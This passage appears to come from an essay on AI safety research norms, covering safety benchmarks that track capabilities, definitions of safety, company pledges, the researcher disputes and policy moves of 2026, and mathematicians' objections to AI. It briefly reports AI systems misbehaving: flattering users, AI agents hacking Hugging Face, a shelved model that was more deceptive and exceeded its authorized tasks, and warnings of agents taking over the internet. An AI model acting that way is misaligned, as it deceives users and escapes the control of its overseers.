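| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer the user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench looked like further tests of capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capabilities. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low, which is sensible because chance can easily produce correlations of 0.3 in a sample of only 26 models.

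The more capable models were better at telling right from wrong but also more likely to flatter. Human feedback cannot be the whole reason for the flattery, since Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation between capability and flattery in base models, which have not been trained on human feedback. The weapons result is less informative, because a model that can answer more biology questions will naturally be able to answer more of the dangerous ones.

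Two measures of the same property can also give opposite results. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when he gives a 70% chance of rain. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy among the language models, whereas a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together:

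Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p),

where p is how often the model is right when it expresses a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. Take a model that always says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, and another that always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the first has a Brier score of 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09, and the second has a score of 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24. A company could therefore improve its "calibration" by making its model more accurate, without making it any more honest about its doubts.

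Warnings from a benchmark's designers don't always prevent such mistakes. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions with too little information to answer and, for comparison, another set that gives the answer. Scores on the second set had a correlation of 0.77 with capabilities. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these scores as a measure of safety.

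All these figures describe models available by mid-2024, which were far weaker than those of December 2026. The correlations have probably changed since, as some had before. For example, researchers built the language test ANLI from examples that fooled the best models of its time. Ren and colleagues think it may have measured something distinct from capabilities then, but by 2024 its correlation with capabilities was 0.82. They recommend that designers report this correlation for every new safety benchmark, and that developers check it again as training methods change.

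### Why a correlated benchmark may still matter

A high correlation doesn't make a property unimportant. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug needs a true answer, whether the model became truthful through special training or through size alone. A correlation also doesn't show that improving one thing will improve the other. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but reading lessons don't make children taller.

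Ren and colleagues mostly draw a narrower conclusion, that if truthfulness improves whenever models grow, companies will deliver it anyway, and safety researchers should work on problems that growth doesn't affect or makes worse. This is similar to Critch's reason for scoring robustness so low, but it rests on a measurement that others can repeat. Its weakness is that average scores may keep rising while rare and dangerous failures remain. Some alignment researchers expect this because they think a system's skills may carry over to new situations more readily than its alignment. Ren and colleagues answer that if such failures persist, the current alignment benchmarks are not capturing them. That is a good criticism of the benchmarks, but it does not show that the research behind them is useless.

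A correlation across different models also doesn't discredit a paper that tests its method on a single model. If the face recognition group keeps its model's accuracy at 97% and improves only the calibration, the lower Brier score reflects a real improvement. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that researchers will keep capabilities fixed in this way once a benchmark becomes popular, since using a better model will be the easiest way to improve the score.

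A low correlation proves even less, because a benchmark that gave every model a random number would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues say that their test cannot show whether a benchmark is good. It can catch some false claims of progress on safety, but people still have to argue about whether a benchmark measures a harm worth preventing.

### What counts as safety research

Ren and colleagues would define AI safety as a set of research goals that experiments can separate from general progress in capabilities. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini instead define it by its purpose. They count any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from a biased hiring program to the end of humanity.

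Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to reserving the term "AI safety" for work on catastrophes caused by future systems. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and the same causes often produce both small and large harms. For example, a language model's training data can lead it to write both hate speech and instructions for a bomb. If only catastrophes count, two groups could run similar experiments, and only the group that added a paragraph about future systems would be doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think such boundaries affect which projects get money and which experts governments consult. They want the same conferences to publish work on both kinds of harm, and companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

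Some researchers fear that judging research by how much harm it prevents would draw effort away from preventing catastrophes. *What Is AI Safety?* replies that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it would not always do so. Their reply assumes that people can compare the harms fairly, which is difficult when one harm is visible in court records and the other has never happened.

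David Krueger worries about how the meaning of "AI safety" has changed. By his account, people concerned about extinction adopted the term around 2015, partly to gain respectability by including problems such as self-driving car crashes. This worked well enough that many people who call themselves AI safety researchers don't work on extinction at all. Others then promoted the term "existential safety" to recover the original meaning. Critch also distinguishes existential safety from AI safety, and both from alignment, because a system can do exactly what its owner wants and still endanger everyone else. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger adds that even a well-aligned system is hard to trust, since nobody can reliably check its goals.

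Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition fits the everyday meaning of safety better, and it would include a study of wrongful arrests after face recognition errors. But it does little to prevent safetywashing, because authors can easily claim a good aim. A test of measured effects is harder to game, but it leaves out philosophical work on what people should want from AI, because that work produces no score to correlate. Neither approach covers benefit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explicitly exclude work that aims to help people flourish, so a field could be full of safety research by their definition and still do little good.

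### Safety as a speciality or as everyone's job

Safety specialists would still be useful if every researcher treated safety as part of success, as Russell wants and as bridge builders already do. Without specialists, the main risk is that safety work would get done only where it pays. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, describes safety as expensive and as a common good, which gives people too little reason to invest in it. For example, suppose a precaution costs a company $10 million and prevents $1 billion of expected damage, of which $5 million would have fallen on the company. The world gains far more than the precaution costs, but the company loses $5 million by taking it. Specialists whose grants and careers depend on preventing that damage have a reason to work on it anyway.

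Hendrycks and colleagues also think a strong community of safety researchers would make precautions cheaper and give regulators solutions they could require. Without such a community, a conference would depend on reviewers with no special training to distinguish real progress on safety from a larger model that scores better on TruthfulQA. Authors would also have more reason to describe ordinary work as safety research, which Ren and colleagues say researchers already do to attract grants.

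Keeping safety as a speciality also has a drawback, because everyone else may feel excused from it. Deborah Raji raised this objection in 2020 to leaving the effects of AI to specialists. Specialists may also arrive too late. The designers of the internet didn't plan for attackers, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate, from a report for the US Defense Department, that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They use the figure to argue for starting safety research soon, but it also counts against leaving safety to people who see a system only after others have designed it.

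Critch would like most AI researchers to move into the study of how people and machines interact, because they would then have to think about human beings more often. That would spread concern for safety without requiring every author to become an expert on extinction. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer a division of labor in which capabilities researchers concentrate on AI's benefits and safety researchers on its worst risks, with the two groups working together as security engineers do with other programmers.

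Computer security suggests that a field can rely on both specialists and ordinary researchers for safety. It has its own conferences and experts, but ordinary programmers are still expected to know that they shouldn't store passwords as plain text. Similarly, a group building a face recognition model would run the basic checks itself, and specialists would work out how an attacker might fool the model. This wouldn't settle who should decide whether the police ought to have it.

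## Companies, governments and dissenting researchers, 2023 to 2026

Reviewers and safety specialists can judge only the research they are shown. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3 in a NeurIPS paper with the longest impact statement in the proceedings. In March 2023 it introduced GPT-4, a much stronger model, in a technical report on its own website that left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI gave "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons, and no reviewer could ask which mattered more. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead.

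A conference has power over authors who need it to accept their papers, such as the doctoral student on the face recognition paper. A company that sells its model directly to the public does not need to publish a paper about it, and a conference cannot flag a product. Company researchers still publish a great deal, but their employers choose what they publish. Conference rules therefore cover university research fairly thoroughly but hardly apply to the strongest AI systems.

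### Nobody to speak for the field

In a 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, Moshe Vardi argued that AI researchers' worries about the direction of their field called for collective action, because a single researcher or conference can do as little about them as one person can about climate change. But he doubted that the field could act together. AAAI and the organization that runs IJCAI, a rival general conference, are separate societies, and past attempts to bring them together failed. NeurIPS, which drew more than 13,000 people in 2023, belongs to another organization. Vardi saw an even deeper division between universities and industry. Six technology companies were each worth more than a trillion dollars, and he wrote that their research budgets were far larger than what governments spent on computing research.

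Vardi wanted one of the professional societies to convene the whole field to discuss its future. AAAI has gone some way towards this. In 2023, several of its past and present leaders published a letter through the society offering "a balanced perspective" on the promise and risks of AI. In January 2026, its conference held an hour-long panel on the future of AI with four former presidents, three of whom, Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman and Manuela Veloso, had also served on the society's panel of 2008 and 2009. Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) credits AAAI with working with researchers and policymakers on guidance. These discussions are useful, but the 2026 panel places no obligation on companies.

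People outside the professional societies have been blunter. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for treating that risk as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, which was easier because it did not say what signatories should do. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians wrote to the president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, as Green (2026) announced in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and stated that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. That makes them more credible than people with a financial stake in those companies, but they have no authority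 over AI laboratories.

### What the companies promise and what binds them

The leading companies already state goals much like the one Russell wanted for the whole field. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It also promises to stop competing with another careful, value-aligned project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building such a system first. Anthropic describes its mission as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Taken literally, these goals mean that a harmful system would fail by either company's own standard.

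But companies can reword such statements. In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 mentions neither safety nor financial return. The new wording matches OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the company may only have wanted its documents to agree, but it made the change while reorganizing to raise more money from investors. Dropping "safely" also changed the meaning, since a technology can benefit humanity on balance and still do serious harm. AFP's *At UN, OpenAI's Altman calls 'for extreme care' in AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point at the United Nations in September 2026, when he said that the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits seem too important to slow down.

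The law gives these missions some force. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors who fail to do this, so a demonstrator whom police misidentify using a company's software cannot enforce its mission. OpenAI accepted a stricter duty in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed its reorganization. On questions of safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and a safety committee can stop a release. Those terms probably matter more than the word "safely" in a tax filing, because public officials can act if OpenAI breaks them.

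Purely voluntary promises have lasted less well. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not control their risks. It has since removed that pledge (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world might become less safe. This is a serious argument, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the pledge. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

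Companies sometimes act against their immediate interests. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), described the model as more deceptive and worse at staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and to convince governments that their models were not too dangerous.

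In this case OpenAI held back a model because it failed the company's own safety standard. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so, since customers don't want an assistant that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. The test of its commitment would be whether it held back a dangerous model that customers loved. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. An article by Jasper Jackson in the newsletter *Transformer* had a headline saying that scrapping the model looked like a good call but that OpenAI "shouldn't be the one to make it".

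### The disputes of autumn 2026

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought American companies could agree to slow down, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

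Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026). This is good evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

Anthropic's own staff disputed little of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, believed that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry needed to slow down. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* his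 warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers deny this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly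 about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three disclosed and what the policies allowed. A company may have good reasons to protect information about a powerful model, even from well-meaning staff. But insiders who can lose their jobs over how they talk to evaluators will tell them less, whatever the company intended.

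### Staying or leaving

The day before OpenAI announced the dismissals, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio used an open letter in *Transformer* (2026) to tell safety-minded researchers, some of whom he had trained, to leave such companies. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He also concedes that staff have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than anyone outside. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because those efforts sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of "making the next model easier to ship". He rejects the argument that a company must win because its rivals, or China, would behave worse.

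Bengio also has an openly acknowledged interest in the matter. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and it needs staff. In the letter, he says Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. Critics doubt that his design will be as safe as he hopes or ready in time to matter.

Part of the disagreement is about replacement. Suppose a safety researcher at a company prevents 10 units of harm a year, and a replacement would prevent 8. Staying then prevents only 2 extra units, so the researcher should leave for any outside job that prevents 3. The same reasoning applies to pretraining work like Coxon's. If a researcher speeds up a dangerous project by 10 units and a replacement would speed it up by 9, leaving slows it by only 1. One resignation therefore usually changes less than either side suggests. But if 200 people leave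 together, the company will run out of equally good replacements and each departure will have a larger effect, so it makes sense for Bengio to write to all of them at once. This argument resembles Janet Kourany's comparison of a scientific community with a trade union.

A researcher who quits and keeps quiet meets the duty to stop contributing to harm, but not the duty to help prevent it. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. His move takes his knowledge to an organization that can check companies' claims, which answers Bengio's appeal and keeps some of the advantages of staying. But few people can do this, and METR still depends on what companies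 let it see.

The events of that autumn don't clearly favor either staying or resigning. People who stayed at OpenAI ran the tests that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Antonin, Coxon's resignation drew more than 115 million views and prompted lawmakers to call for regulation. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key colleagues who stayed publicly endorsed his warning. Their support is probably part of the reason his resignation got so much attention, since a company can more easily dismiss a critic whom nobody inside supports. Staying seems defensible for a safety researcher as long as they can delay a release and are free to tell outsiders what the tests found. It is much harder to defend for someone who makes models more capable and believes, as Coxon did, that the project may kill everyone.

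### A result too dangerous to publish

Companies also have to decide what to do with discoveries that are correct and dangerous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They told the American government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

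Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing such results helps everyone because it exposes flaws in a proposed standard before banks adopt it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was just choosing replacements for its old ones. By contrast, the December findings concern cryptography that people already rely on, so publishing them could help thieves before anyone has had time to switch.

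Like the fission papers that Leo Szilard wanted to keep secret, these results are dangerous because they are right. The companies also share his other difficulty, that someone else may find the same thing. Suppose that each research group looking for a weakness has a 2% chance of finding it in any month. If five groups look for seven months, the secret has a 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, chance of lasting. Over three years, that chance falls below 3%. These figures are invented, but two companies did find such weaknesses separately within months, so the real monthly chance is probably not tiny. Secrecy helps only if people use the time to replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and they urge everyone else to hurry.

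The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a Digg summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause and cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. In her *Fortune* article that week, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Goldwasser argues for disclosing weaknesses carefully but against slowing research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

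Goldwasser is right that people can repair only the weaknesses they know about. Her argument works best in fields such as cryptography, where finding a flaw lets defenders replace what is broken. It works less well for research, such as instructions for making a disease more contagious, that gives attackers something new and defenders no obvious remedy. It also does not settle who should do the research. When American physicists withheld papers in 1940, a committee of physicists read them first. This time, the public has to take the word of two companies that the threat is not immediate, and both sell the models that found it. Restricting these results was reasonable, but OpenAI also gave safety as one of its reasons for not disclosing how it built GPT-4, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's secrecy is necessary or just convenient for it.

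### Governments and courts

If government sets the limits on AI research, those limits will depend on who is governing. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in *Wired* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had sent new instructions to scientists who worked with the US AI Safety Institute. In its agreement with them, NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected, and it asked them to prioritize economic competitiveness and reducing "ideological bias". But in July that year, the administration's AI Action Plan still recommended more research on how to understand, control and strengthen AI systems, which most people would call safety research.

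The US government has remained inconsistent. It supported the first International AI Safety Report but declined to sign the second, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). It also pressed Anthropic to let the military use its models without the company's restrictions. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and autonomous operations, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. *The AI Danger In the Making*, an article on the website of HFES, an association of human factors specialists, reports that the company lost government contracts and that the government labeled it "a supply chain risk". The government thus punished Anthropic for refusing the sort of use that worries critics of the face recognition paper.

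Yet by May 2026 the White House was considering tests of powerful models before their release. Hardin (2026) of the Future of Life Institute argued that only Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model broadly had kept it from wreaking havoc on the internet. An executive order then set up a working group on AI. Aguirre, the institute's president, welcomed the order and said trusting the companies had never been a viable policy.

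Several states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the smallest such company's revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose their own standards and follow them, and do less to decide what is safe enough.

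On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. One obvious difficulty is that California's main law of this kind generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and any loss from human extinction is still hypothetical. The case may also leave the public knowing less about what the companies expect, because lawyers will advise executives to stop giving candid warnings if those warnings become evidence in court.

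A funder or government can change what researchers work on within weeks, as the instructions of March 2025 show. Russell's supporters can therefore make the practical argument that researchers who pursue safety only because a sponsor asks for it may stop when the sponsor changes its mind. They are more likely to keep following a standard after an election if they learned it as part of their subject.

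### Mathematicians say what mathematics is for

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted on his blog. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that it came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The medalists accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of mathematics, conceptual understanding. They objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They thought a flood of true statements that nobody has understood could harm mathematics, especially if companies rush to announce results without crediting earlier work or explaining the new ideas.

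In this argument, as in Russell's, the machine does well on the measure, and the people who set it discover that they wanted something else. For a long time the difference hardly mattered in mathematics, because anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly understood something new. The declaration also shows that researchers can judge a correct result a failure, or at least a poor success, by their own field's standard. But the standard it defends is understanding, not safety or benefit to society, so it supports the form of Russell's claim more than its content.

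Not all mathematicians accept this account of their field. Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to understand, and treat problems as a means, to those who mainly want to solve problems, and treat understanding as the means. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he didn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues, and himself, that their temperament was wrong. If mathematicians cannot agree on a single goal, researchers in a field as mixed as AI are unlikely to find it easier.

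Two other critics wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that what counts as understanding keeps changing, and that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully digested. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about the goal but finds the declaration naive. He writes that companies have commercial aims and were never governed by mathematicians' norms. He adds that mathematical institutions have rewarded people for producing papers, so it would be odd to blame machines for becoming efficient at it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly argues that the field had mistaken a by-product of its work for the work itself long before AI models existed.

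Doğan's complaint applies equally to machine learning, where codes of ethics put the public good first but review forms don't score it. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular films about mathematics, suggests a remedy in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026). He would give academic credit for explanations that show why an idea is natural, as has long been done for proofs. Changing a field's rewards in this way will affect what students do, which merely announcing its purpose may not.

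The medallists had no mandate to speak for mathematics. They wrote the declaration in about a week, and Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days, an impressive number but not a vote by the profession. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published in June, has a better claim to speak for the field because it grew out of a workshop and has the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It calls for collaborations with industry to follow the same standards as academic research, according to Leiden University (2026). Michael Harris, who helped write it, also calls understanding the primary goal of mathematics in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026). As Vardi pointed out, AI research has no body of comparable standing. Even the International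 Mathematical Union cannot stop a company from proving theorems, and the medallists wrote that the outcome will largely depend on the people who control the technology.

Mathematicians have a strong claim to judge whether a proof has helped them understand something, because the understanding is theirs. AI researchers cannot claim the same authority over whether their work is beneficial, because most of the people their systems help or harm are outside the field. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, argued on a Harvard panel that month against leaving such judgments to a fixed set of approved organizations. *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026) reports that Ghosh wants evaluations to measure effects on people as well as the behavior of systems, and wants the public to be able to report problems. The face recognition group can establish by itself that its error rate fell from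 3% to 2%, but it would have to ask the people being filmed to find out whether anyone is better off.
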